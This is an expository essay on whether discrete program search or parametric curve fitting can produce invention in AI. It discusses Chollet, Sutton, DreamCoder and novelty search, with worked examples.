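# Discrete program search and parametric curve fitting as routes to invention in AI

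## Program search, curve fitting and the dispute between them

Discrete program search and parametric curve fitting are two ways for a computer to work out a rule from examples. In program search, the computer searches possible programs, each made of separate symbols, for one that passes a test. In curve fitting, it starts with a function of fixed form, such as a neural network, and adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs match the data. Curve fitting produced most of the AI systems the public knows, including language models. Whether it can also produce inventions is disputed.

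François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks and founded the ARC Prize competition, holds that parametric curve fitting cannot produce invention on its own. He made the case in "How We Get To AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a talk dated 16 June 2025 by the Y Combinator Startup Podcast's *François Chollet* (2025). According to getAbstract's summary, *François Chollet*, he argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is good at perception but bad at exact step-by-step rules, and that a machine that invents rather than automates will also need discrete program search. The Decoder's report on the talk describes a design in which a neural network narrows the options and a symbolic search assembles a program from those that remain. Two other camps disagree. One credits invention to the cycle of trying, evaluating and selecting, whatever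 is being varied. The other holds that gradient training already finds programs inside neural networks.

### Searching for a program

Suppose an unknown rule turns 0 into 0, 1 into 1, 2 into 4 and 3 into 9. What does it give for 10?

A program search begins with primitives, the smallest pieces a program may contain. Here they can be the input x, the number 1, addition and multiplication. A grammar fixes how the pieces combine: each operation takes two inputs, and each input is x, 1 or the result of another operation. The four pairs of numbers serve as the test. *Narcissus* (2026), a paper on program synthesis (generating programs automatically from examples or specifications), states the test formally: a program p solves the task if p(i) = o for every pair of input i and output o. The paper adds that checking one candidate against the pairs takes little computation, but finding one that passes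 takes a lot.

The search can start with the smallest programs, "x" and "1". Both fail; "x", for example, returns 2 for an input of 2 instead of 4. Eight programs contain a single operation. One of them, x + x, is right for 0 and 2 but wrong for 1 and 3. Another, x\*x, is right for all four inputs, so the search stops after at most ten programs. For an input of 10, x\*x returns 100.

Longer programs also fit the same four pairs. If subtraction is among the primitives, one of them adds x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) to x\*x. The extra term is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the program still fits all four pairs, but at 10 the term equals 5,040 and the program returns 5,140. The search gave the better answer only because it reached the shorter program first. A preference for short programs partly substitutes for data, which helps explain why program search can work with very few examples.

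The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length, a problem called combinatorial explosion. With the four original primitives, there are 64 programs containing two operations, 640 containing three and 7,168 containing four. A more useful vocabulary of 30 primitives gives 30⁵, or 24.3 million, sequences of length 5, and 30¹⁰, about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, of length 10. A computer testing a million sequences a second would finish the first set in 24 seconds but would take nearly 19 years to finish the second. Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives combinatorial explosion as the reason conventional program synthesis yields only very short programs.

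Much of the field's effort therefore goes into shrinking the space or searching it in a better order. According to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), the most basic way to shrink it is to use a domain-specific language, a programming language that contains only the operations relevant to one kind of task. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) describes a tension between making the space expressive enough for real problems and keeping it small enough to search. If the language lacks an operation that the answer needs and cannot build it from the others, no search will find the answer.

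*Herb.jl* (2025), which presents a software library for program synthesis, sorts search methods into three families by the order in which they visit programs. Top-down search starts from an empty outline and fills its holes. Bottom-up search, which found x\*x above, joins small complete programs into larger ones. Stochastic search starts from some program and repeatedly changes parts of it at random. This family includes genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs and keeps the fittest. All three can use a heuristic, a score that lets the computer try the more promising candidates first.

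A language model can also supply the candidate programs. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) describes Ryan Greenblatt's attempt on ARC-AGI, Chollet's 2019 set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, ran them all on the puzzle's examples, and scored 43%. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each equal gain required multiplying that number by the same factor. Knoop and Chollet estimate that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, o3 scored 76% at a cost of about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000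 per puzzle.

### Fitting a curve

For the same four pairs, curve fitting instead starts with a parametric model, a function whose form is fixed but whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A very small example is y = w·x², which has one parameter, w.

Let w start at 0.5. For inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the model outputs 0, 0.5, 2 and 4.5, while the data values are 0, 1, 4 and 9. A loss function combines these errors into one number. The usual choice for a problem like this is the average of the squared errors, here (0 + 0.25 + 4 + 20.25)/4 = 6.125. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w as −24.5, so a small increase in w lowers the loss by about 24.5 times as much. Gradient descent changes w in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step is 0.01 × 24.5 =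 0.245, so w becomes 0.745 and the loss falls to about 1.59.

Each repetition of the step closes 49% of the remaining gap. After ten steps w is 0.9994, and the model gives 99.94 for an input of 10, where the rule gives 100. The error grows with the input. For 1,000, the model gives about 999,405 and the rule gives a million. More steps can make the error for any given input as small as desired, but the program x\*x has no error.

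In a neural network the procedure is the same, with millions or billions of parameters and a slope for each. It works at that scale because the slopes show which way to move every parameter at once, so the computer doesn't have to try the alternatives one by one. Programs have no such slopes to follow, because there is nothing halfway between, for example, x + x and x\*x.

A language model is a parametric model that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, given the text "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". During training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the real text, so it is about 0.82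 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". A gradient step then shifts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable, and training continues on more text.

The *Text generation* chapter of Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* gives a small example, a language model with 41 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model trains on just under a billion tokens of web text in about 58,000 steps, with a learning rate of at most 0.0002. After training, it predicts the next token correctly about 36% of the time on held-out text. The chapter describes the model as undertrained. It is also much smaller than most current language models, which have between a couple of billion and trillions of parameters.

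The computer produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, it draws "all", after which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The parameters do not change during this process. Chollet emphasizes this, and compares a trained model to a static database from which a prompt retrieves something already stored.

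### Where the straight lines go wrong

The model y = w·x² had an advantage because whoever wrote it already suspected a square. Someone without that suspicion might join the four points with straight segments instead. That choice is realistic, since neural networks built from the common "rectified linear" unit compute the same kind of function, made of flat pieces joined at their edges, in many more dimensions.

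The segments pass through all four points, so their loss is zero. The last segment runs from (2, 4) to (3, 9) and rises by 5 for every unit of x. Extended to x = 10, it reaches 9 + 7 × 5 = 44, while the true value is 100.

The failure came from the form of the model, although people often present such examples as defeats for gradient descent. The segments already had a loss of zero, so no other optimiser could have improved on it. Gradient descent works well when the model has a suitable form, such as the general quadratic y = ax² + bx + c, even though this form doesn't indicate that b and c should be zero. On these four points the loss has a single minimum, at a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, and gradient descent approaches it. Starting from zero with the same learning rate as before, it needs about 4,000 steps to bring the prediction for x = 10 within 0.01 of 100.

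A program search can fail in the same way. If its language has addition, constants and "if x is less than", but no multiplication, the graph of every program in the space is made of straight pieces. One program that passes the test returns x below 1, 3x − 2 from 1 to 2, and 5x − 6 from 2 on. It computes 3x and 5x by repeated addition. For an input of 10, it returns 44.

A defender of Chollet could fairly reply that somebody had to choose the quadratic, whereas the search built x\*x from general-purpose parts. Somebody chose those parts too, so the difference is one of degree, but a handful of primitives covers far more kinds of rule than a formula with three coefficients. A large neural network also covers a great many. Fitting a parabola doesn't show how many exact rules gradient descent can find in such a network, which has to be tested empirically.

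### Two questions instead of one

Knoop and Chollet compare the two methods. In machine learning, the model is a differentiable parametric function trained by gradient descent, and the main obstacle is the need for a dense sampling of data. In program synthesis, the model is a graph of operators from a domain-specific language, found by combinatorial search, and the main obstacle is combinatorial explosion. The comparison is accurate for typical cases, but it links the kind of object a method produces to how the method finds it. These can vary independently, so there are four combinations, and the rule behind the four pairs can illustrate each.

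| | Found by search | Found by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete object** (a program) | Try expressions in order of size until x\*x passes | Train a weighted blend of x\*x and x + x, then keep only the expression with the larger weight |
| **Continuous object** (adjustable numbers) | Change w at random and keep each change that lowers the loss | Move w against the slope of the loss |

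The blend in the upper right creates a halfway point between two programs that otherwise have none. The model is p·(x\*x) + (1 − p)·(x + x), which has a slope with respect to p. Gradient descent drives p towards 1, and rounding p to exactly 1 leaves only the program x\*x. The lower left is the reverse case, in which blind trial and selection sets the numbers of an ordinary parametric model. This is usually slower than gradient descent but doesn't require a slope.

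Chollet's miniature language model belongs in the lower right. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system that belongs in the upper left. It contains no neural network. An evolutionary search, guided by pattern-matchers, looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version of Chollet's benchmark, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of about $0.000035 each. The score is modest, but it shows that a system in the upper-left cell can work even when the search gets no help from a trained model.

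The categories in the table are less distinct than they look. Chollet concedes in his textbook that discrete and continuous are more like ends of a spectrum, because a continuous function can embed a discrete program and a digital computer represents "continuous" quantities as ones and zeros. Many systems also combine parts that belong in different cells of the table. In Greenblatt's system, gradient descent produced GPT-4o, which is continuous, and a search then selected programs, which are discrete.

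The mixed cells matter most for judging Chollet's claim. If a system in the upper left invents something, either its discrete programs or its search could be responsible. A discovery by a system that searches over continuous numbers would be evidence for search and against the need for discrete symbols. A discovery by a system that reaches exact programs through gradient descent would be evidence for discrete symbols and against the need for search.

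## The case that only discrete search invents

Chollet claims that program search is necessary for invention because curve fitting, however large the model, leaves out an operation that invention depends on. The examples that fit this view best are radio antennas whose odd shapes came from simulated evolution; AlphaGo, the Go program whose move 37 in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol startled professional players; and AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and automatic tests select among the results. In each case a computer built many discrete candidates, scored them and kept the best. But AlphaGo searched over moves in a game, not over programs. Also, the success of these systems cannot show that other methods fail, so Chollet needs an argument about what a trained network lacks to justify the word "only".

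### A store of patterns

In Deep Learning with Python, Chollet compares a language model to an "interpolative" database that holds programs as well as facts. When a user asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves an explanation of sorting, then retrieves a program for changing style and applies it. Infinitely many intermediate items lie between any two stored ones, so Chollet accepts that the model can produce sentences nobody has written before. But he denies that it can put together a new program for a problem unlike anything in its training data.

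Some of Chollet's evidence is now out of date. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The web contains many copies of a trick question in which both weigh one kilo, and the model repeated the answer to that question. Developers later patched the best-known cases, and Chollet reports that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing such failures and supplying better answers. These failures show that a network can retrieve a familiar answer instead of answering the question asked, but they don't establish the premise his argument needs, that networks can only retrieve.

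Chollet explains novelty with the "kaleidoscope hypothesis", the idea that the world's apparent variety comes from a small number of reusable pieces in endlessly new arrangements. A person from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might call it a metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. On this account, inventors always work by extracting reusable pieces, or abstractions, from experience and recombining them to fit a new problem. Rocket engineers can reach the moon in one or a few attempts because they derive the trajectory from physical laws, whereas a network learning from launches alone would need tens of thousands, or even millions. Chollet grants that gradient descent extracts abstractions too, but it needs far more data than a person does and extracts them only during training. After training the parameters stay fixed, and he holds that the network then has no way to recombine what it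 has stored.

### Distance and exact structure

The next step is about what kind of piece can be recombined. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction by how they relate one thing to another.

Value-centric abstraction compares things by distance. Someone who finds many beetles in a garden can group them by overall resemblance and average each group into a prototype. A new beetle then goes in the group with the nearest prototype. Prototypes are approximate, and they become reliable only after many examples. Chollet thinks this kind of abstraction underlies perception and intuition, and that deep learning is very good at it.

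Program-centric abstraction works by matching structure exactly. A programmer who sees the same sequence of steps in two functions can move those steps into a third function that both call. If each program is drawn as a graph of operations, the shared part must have the same operations, connected in the same way, in both graphs. Two instances can be enough to form an abstraction. According to Chollet, reasoning and planning depend on this kind of abstraction, and deep learning has almost no ability to generate it.

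Exactness matters for invention because errors compound when pieces are combined. According to the textbook, language models add numbers correctly about 70% of the time without a calculator or code. If errors are independent, a procedure that chains ten such additions is correct less than 3% of the time. An exact adder can be used in a procedure of any length. Chollet makes the same point about sorting. A network trained on a lot of data to sort lists of five numbers still makes occasional mistakes and needs complete retraining to sort lists of ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

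The last step requires search because exact pieces either fit together or don't. With no gradient to follow, a computer must try combinations and test them. Chollet adds that training may never find the right program, even if a network could in principle represent it. He came to this view while working on theorem proving at Google with the researcher Christian Szegedy.

This last step is the weakest, and Chollet's own textbook gives a reason to doubt it. The book attributes the success of the leading entries in the 2024 ARC Prize to test-time adaptation, in which the system searches or learns while it works on the puzzle. One form is test-time training, which uses gradient descent to adjust some of the network's parameters on the puzzle's own examples. If that counts as adapting to something new, the obstacle to adapting was that the parameters were frozen, and gradient descent can help remove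 it.

Chollet has also had to revise a forecast. In a 2024 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI within a year. OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in December 2024, at great expense, and the textbook says it showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence. He can fairly answer that o3 worked through each problem at length, while earlier language models answered from a single pass of retrieval. In the interview he had already placed the two methods on one scale, on which program search recombines a very small set of primitives deeply and a language model recombines an enormous memorised set shallowly. On this version of his view, invention requires deep recombination, and a trained network by itself does too little of it. This is easier to defend than the claim that networks do none, but it makes the dispute one of degree.

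### A network to guide the search

Chollet, like his critics, dismisses unaided search. He writes that a computer could in principle solve every ARC-AGI puzzle by trying every possible program, but that this would show no intelligence. He defines intelligence as an efficiency ratio between the information a system starts with, from experience or built-in knowledge, and the range of new situations it can then handle. A search that succeeds only by using enormous computing power therefore bypasses the problem.

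His remedy is to copy human programmers, who consider only a handful of approaches before they start typing. A neural network would supply the equivalent of their intuition. If the network narrows the choice at each position from 30 primitives to three, the number of possible sequences of length ten falls from about 590 trillion to 59,049, which can be tested in a fraction of a second at a million a second. But if the network leaves out the right primitive 5% of the time at each position, it will exclude the correct sequence about 40% of the time, so a practical system must be able to go back and widen its choices.

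Chollet expects such guidance to work because he thinks the space of useful programs "may look a lot like a continuous manifold", a smooth surface on which neighbouring points resemble each other. A network trained on millions of successful searches could learn its shape. This is in tension with the rest of his case, because curve fitting works best on smooth surfaces. If useful programs lie on one, the network may play a large part in finding new programs, although the search would still have to assemble exact pieces and reject the combinations that fail.

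Chollet also wants to combine the two methods inside the finished program. AlphaGo is an early example. People wrote the tree search that explores sequences of moves, and gradient descent trained the networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. Chollet attributes most of the intelligence it shows to the human programmers. In the systems he envisions, the computer would also produce the algorithmic parts, choosing among loops, conditions, variables and data structures. Gradient descent could train some modules, but the whole program would have no usable gradient from end to end, so discrete search would have to assemble it. According to getAbstract's summary of the 2025 talk, successful new combinations would go back into a shared library, much as software engineers publish code for others to reuse.

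### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is a small-scale working system of this kind. Ndea, the laboratory that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, calls the DreamCoder paper influential. The system starts with a few primitives and a set of related tasks, each consisting of examples, and then repeats a three-phase cycle.

1. In the waking phase, it searches for a program that solves each task. It tries the programs it considers most probable first, and it keeps those that reproduce the examples.
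2. In the abstraction phase, it compares the solutions. It rewrites them in equivalent forms to expose structure they share, and turns a shared piece into a new library function if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network to look at a task's examples and predict which library functions the solution will use. The training data come from tasks it has already solved and from "fantasies", which are random programs built from the library and run to produce examples of their own.

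The next waking phase uses the larger library and the better-trained network. The abstraction phase automates program-centric abstraction, and the network supplies the intuition.

A hypothetical example shows why the library helps so much. Suppose the answer to a hard task is ten primitives long and consists of the same five-primitive routine twice. With 30 primitives, a blind search again has 590 trillion possible sequences to cover. If an easier task needs the routine only once, the search can find it among 24.3 million sequences. Adding the routine to the library as a 31st primitive shortens the hard task's answer to two pieces, and there are only 961 sequences of that length.

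DreamCoder could sort lists with a short program because it had already learned functions to build on. It first learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. Written in the original primitives, the same sorting program contains 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

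DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a program-synthesis competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Given numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it found 93% of them after eight learning cycles. It first built up operations on vectors, then a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

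These experiments rediscovered laws that people already knew, so they provide no example of an invention that was new to the world. People also chose the tasks, including the simpler ones that made the useful routines worth learning, and the tasks were far smaller than most open scientific problems. The experiments are still good evidence that a machine can enlarge its own vocabulary and so find programs that its search could not practically have reached before.

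### Searching for generators instead of artefacts

In *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, Ventura and Brown reach a similar preference for programs through a different argument. Their field, computational creativity, often describes creating as a search through all possible artefacts. They argue that such a search is infeasible in all but the simplest domains.

Let B be the set of all possible artefacts and G the set of good ones. The density of good artefacts, d = |G|/|B|, is the chance that a random pick is good. There are 17,576 strings of three letters, and 1,340 of them are valid Scrabble words, so d is about 7.6% and random typing soon produces a word. Ventura and Brown also consider the library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which holds every possible 410-page book. They estimate that the share of its books made up entirely of English words, in any order, is about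 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰.

One proposal is to search for short programs that generate good artefacts. Its measure of value comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest programs that produce given objects. An object is trivial if a short program produces it quickly, random if only a long program can produce it, and interesting if a short program can produce it but must run for a long time. A complete table of perfect moves in checkers is a plausible example of an interesting object, because the rules fit on a page but working out the table takes an enormous amount of computation.

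The first half of the argument is weaker than it appears, because density gives the odds only for a blind search, and few real searches are blind. Suppose the target is a single string of 100 characters from Borges's alphabet of 29 symbols. A random guess has about one chance in 10¹⁴⁶ of being right. But if an evaluator reports how many characters are correct, a computer can settle one position at a time and finish within 3,000 tries, even though the density is the same. Real evaluators are seldom this informative, but whether a search is feasible depends on how informative its evaluator is, which density doesn't measure.

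Language models are an even more direct counterexample. Ventura and Brown call them "a creative dead end" because the models reproduce the distribution of their training data, but concede that they are surprisingly good at producing coherent English. Ventura and Brown estimate that random typing produces a sentence's worth of real words about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Language models are fitted curves, and they do this routinely. Producing coherent English doesn't make them creative, but the density argument was supposed to show that finding such rare strings requires a search over programs.

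Ventura and Brown's own proposal is also hard to carry out. A program exactly 40 bits long has room for only about eight symbols from a vocabulary of 30, yet there are about 1.1 trillion such programs. If each must run for an hour before it produces anything worth judging, testing them all would take about 125 million years of computer time. Ventura and Brown acknowledge two further difficulties: finding a good search program is itself a search, and no algorithm can compute their measures of value in every case. They conclude only that the space of short programs "may be small enough" to search. Their argument is a good reason to look for compact generators, and DreamCoder's results suggest how to make that practical, but the argument doesn't rule out other ways of narrowing the space.

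### Symbolic descent

Ndea is Chollet's attempt to build the system he describes. According to Y Combinator's *Ndea*, it was founded in 2024 and has a team of 15. Its original plan, described on its home page, was to use a neural network to guide a search for programs that explain the data perfectly. On the same page, Ndea considers deep learning and program synthesis "equally important" and compares the state of program synthesis in 2025 to that of deep learning in about 2012.

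Chollet described the project more radically in a March 2026 interview on the Y Combinator Startup Podcast, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. In a clip that Ndea posted in April, he said the company was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself" with a method called symbolic descent. According to Summify's summary of the interview, symbolic descent would do for symbolic models what gradient descent does for parametric ones, and it aims to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data.

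That goal is based on the minimum description length principle, which favours the program that takes the fewest bits to write down, including any corrections needed to recover the data exactly. In the first section, x\*x and x\*x + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) both fit the same four pairs. With five symbols available (x, 1, addition, subtraction and multiplication), each symbol takes about 2.3 bits. The short program has three symbols and takes about 7 bits, while the long one has 23 and takes about 53. Neither needs corrections, so the principle favours x\*x.

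With this, a computer can judge which of two programs is better, but it still needs a way to find the better one. Gradient descent follows a slope, and a symbolic counterpart would need some other way to tell which edits bring a program closer to the goal. The public descriptions of symbolic descent state its aim but don't give such a procedure. Neural networks probably still have a part in it, since Ndea advertised in February for a specialist in "search guidance" with experience of deep learning or reinforcement learning. Chollet put the chance of success at around 10 to 15%.

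In the March interview, he also attributed the sudden improvement of coding agents, language models that write and run software, to verifiable rewards, which are training signals from automatic checks such as unit tests. He thought the agents had become more useful without necessarily gaining fluid intelligence, and he expected the same methods to work in other domains that allow formal verification. Mathematics with a computer proof checker is such a domain, so his account was already compatible with the major AI proofs that arrived in the autumn of 2026. It left open whether a proof found that way would count as an invention.

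## The case that invention is trial, evaluation and selection

The automatic checks that Chollet credits with improving coding agents are central to a rival account of invention. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, he describes discovery as trying many things, seeing which work and keeping the best. On this view, the things tried can equally be programs, moves in a game or the parameters of a neural network.

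### Novel or good

Sutton begins with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research both novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes generative AI, meaning models trained on many examples of the right output (supervised learning) to produce similar text, images or video. These models make some of their choices at random. Sutton argues that output that follows the training data is good because the data were good, and output that comes from the randomness is novel, but no output is both. He considers this harmless for most purposes, since a person who wants a document summarised doesn't want anything new in the summary, but devastating for science and mathematics.

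According to Sutton, discovery combines variation, evaluation and selective retention. A generative model provides the variation, but after training it has no way to evaluate what it generates, so a good new idea is lost among the bad ones. If a person evaluates the output by asking for several pictures and keeping the best, the discovery belongs to the whole process, including the person. Sutton is more interested in cases where the evaluation comes from a clear objective, such as checkmate or a completed proof.

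The argument built on the joke is the weak part, because it relies on randomness and data being alternatives. A language model uses both at every token, since its training data shaped the probabilities from which the token is randomly drawn. Suppose a model has learned four suitable words for each of ten places in a sentence, and any combination of them makes sense. It can then produce about a million acceptable sentences, most of which nobody has written. The fitted parabola from the first section produces something new without any randomness, since its nearly exact answer for an input of 10 appears nowhere in the data. Sutton's argument works only if everything good in an output was copied, so any model that generalises is a counterexample.

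Language models can hardly avoid generalising. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) quote the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who explains that there are vastly more possible sequences of words than a model has parameters, so the model has to compress, and compression gives some probability to sequences that never occurred in training. Budd and Scarfe dismiss the result as "quasi-creativity" because it rearranges existing ideas without understanding them. They are objecting to how deep the novelty goes, so they concede that novelty and quality can coincide.

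The more modest claim that a generator alone can't tell its good ideas from its bad ones still holds. Suppose a model has a good new idea once in 1,000 attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail. A perfect evaluator would find at least one good idea in 1,000 independent attempts 63% of the time, and in 5,000 attempts 99% of the time. But no evaluator can find an idea that the model has no chance of producing, so the generator deserves part of the credit for whatever the evaluator finds.

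### Where Sutton and Chollet part

Sutton lists systems that he believes have found things both novel and good. They include AlphaGo; AlphaZero, a related system known for its original style of chess; GT Sophy, which drives simulated racing cars better than any person; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which proves theorems; and Claude Code, which writes and runs software.

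GT Sophy shows most clearly that Sutton's account doesn't require discrete programs. Its policy, the rule that turns information about the car and track into driving, is a neural network, and steering varies continuously. In a simplified version of its training, the network outputs a wheel turn of 10 degrees at a bend, and the computer adds a random change and tries 12. If the lap is faster, a gradient step adjusts the parameters so that the network's output at that bend is closer to 12 next time. The random change is the variation, the lap time is the evaluation, and the gradient step retains the improvement. Gradient descent is part of the discovery process here, so Sutton's claim that discovery is absent from gradient descent can only be true when it is fitting a set of given answers.

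Chollet could reply that finding a faster way round a track is a skill acquired through a huge amount of practice at one fixed task, and that his definition of intelligence penalises this reliance on practice. Both sides can cite DreamCoder as support, because it tries programs, tests them and keeps those that pass, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Sutton and Chollet do share a complaint about today's language models. In the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, the interviewer says the strongest version of Sutton's position is that these models can't learn on the job. Chollet similarly objects that a network's parameters stay fixed after training. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with Javed, his former student, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

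Sutton also sees some discovery in ordinary network training, because it starts from small random parameters. That variation happens only once, and networks tend to lose their ability to learn as training continues. His group's remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a little-used neuron to small random values. This variation is again among continuous numbers and involves no symbols.

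AlphaFold fits the list badly. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has objected to Sutton's treatment of AlphaFold and language models, and there is an inconsistency to explain. AlphaFold learned mainly by supervised learning, from protein structures that laboratories had already determined. It predicts a new protein's structure without testing candidates in the world and keeping those that work. It does estimate its own confidence, but it learned to do that from examples too. If its predictions are both novel and good, then supervised learning can produce output that is both, and Sutton needs another reason to exclude language models.

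Claude Code raises a different difficulty because it is built on a language model. In his speech, Sutton concedes that developers have extended certain language models beyond plain generative AI, and says the limitation applies only to the extent that a model relies on supervised learning alone. By then, developers routinely added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the concession covers most leading models. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), an unsigned commentary, argues that he conflates a model with a system. A language model can supply the variations in a system that uses a compiler or proof checker to evaluate them and a memory to retain the successful ones. On this reading, the speech gives good reason to add evaluators to language models but little reason to abandon them.

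### Blind variation

Sutton credits the three steps to the psychologist Donald Campbell, among others. Campbell's 1960 paper described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* identifies the same mechanism in the philosopher Karl Popper's account of trial and error, and in the problem-solving theory of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who called it "generate and test".

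The word "blind" has caused much of the later confusion about Campbell's theory. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) explains that Campbell never required the variations to be random, and that he didn't base the theory on Darwin, whom Campbell's paper doesn't cite. Alexander Bain had published a similar theory of thought in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton, the theory's most prominent defender in psychology, admits that he wrongly equated "blind" with "random" in earlier work. Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the thinker doesn't yet have good grounds for believing the idea will work. Sutton means much the same when he says that variation is always partly informed and partly blind, and that the blind part corresponds to the discovery.

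Simonton turns this into a formula for how creative an idea is to the person who has it:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the idea comes to mind at once, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that works well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores 0.405. If the same idea is an expert's immediate and confident answer, with p and v both at 0.9, it scores 0.009. Evaluation matters because when v is low, only a test can reveal u. But the formula measures novelty only to the person who has the idea, so an expert's confident answer scores almost nothing even if it is new to the world.

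Campbell's strongest claim was that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Gary Cziko, who defends such theories in *Without Miracles*, worries that the claim can become true by definition. Sutton's version runs the same risk. If creativity by definition includes evaluation, a generator without an evaluator can't be creative, whatever it produces. When a person or a machine gets a new problem right at the first attempt, a defender can always say that the trials took place earlier, during learning. A claim about a particular system can be tested by removing the evaluator, leaving the generator unchanged, and seeing how many of the discoveries disappear.

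Gabora (2013) doubts that the theory describes human creativity at all. In Gabora's example, each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next, so the sketches weren't competing alternatives from which he could select one. This challenges the idea of a fixed objective outside the search, but it doesn't rule out trial and evaluation.

### Searching without a goal

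Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who work on evolutionary computation, use experiments to make a similar challenge. They argue that an objective can steer a search away from what it is meant to find, because the intermediate steps, or stepping stones, often look nothing like the final result. For example, people caught in a woven finger trap must first push their fingers together to free them, which seems to make things worse. Search researchers call an objective deceptive when it misleads a search in this way.

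Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, presented an alternative called novelty search, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The computer describes each candidate's behaviour in numbers and compares it with the current population and an archive of past novelties. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

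where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x. Candidates with high scores become parents of the next ones, and those above a threshold enter the archive, so that going back to the same place stops paying.

They tested it on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot was steered by a neural network that took input from six distance sensors and four sensors for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed the networks' parameters and gradually added neurons and connections. In ordinary runs, a robot was scored by how close it finished to the goal. In novelty runs, the behaviour was the robot's final position, and distance was the square of the gap between two final positions. With k = 2, a robot that stopped 2 and 4 units from its nearest predecessors would score (4 + 16)/2 = 10, and one that stopped 10 and 20 units away would score 250, wherever the goal was.

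The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations.

| Method | Hard maze, runs solved | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Reward novelty | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
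| Select at random | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | not given |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than rewarding nothing in particular. When novelty search solved the maze, it took 35,109 evaluations on average.

Novelty search's advantage depended on the maze and on how people chose to describe the robot's behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could count as novel just by wandering in a new direction outside the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the ordinary method. When they kept the walls but described behaviour by closeness to the goal instead of position, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. The people who set up the search knew that position mattered, even though the search itself ignored the goal.

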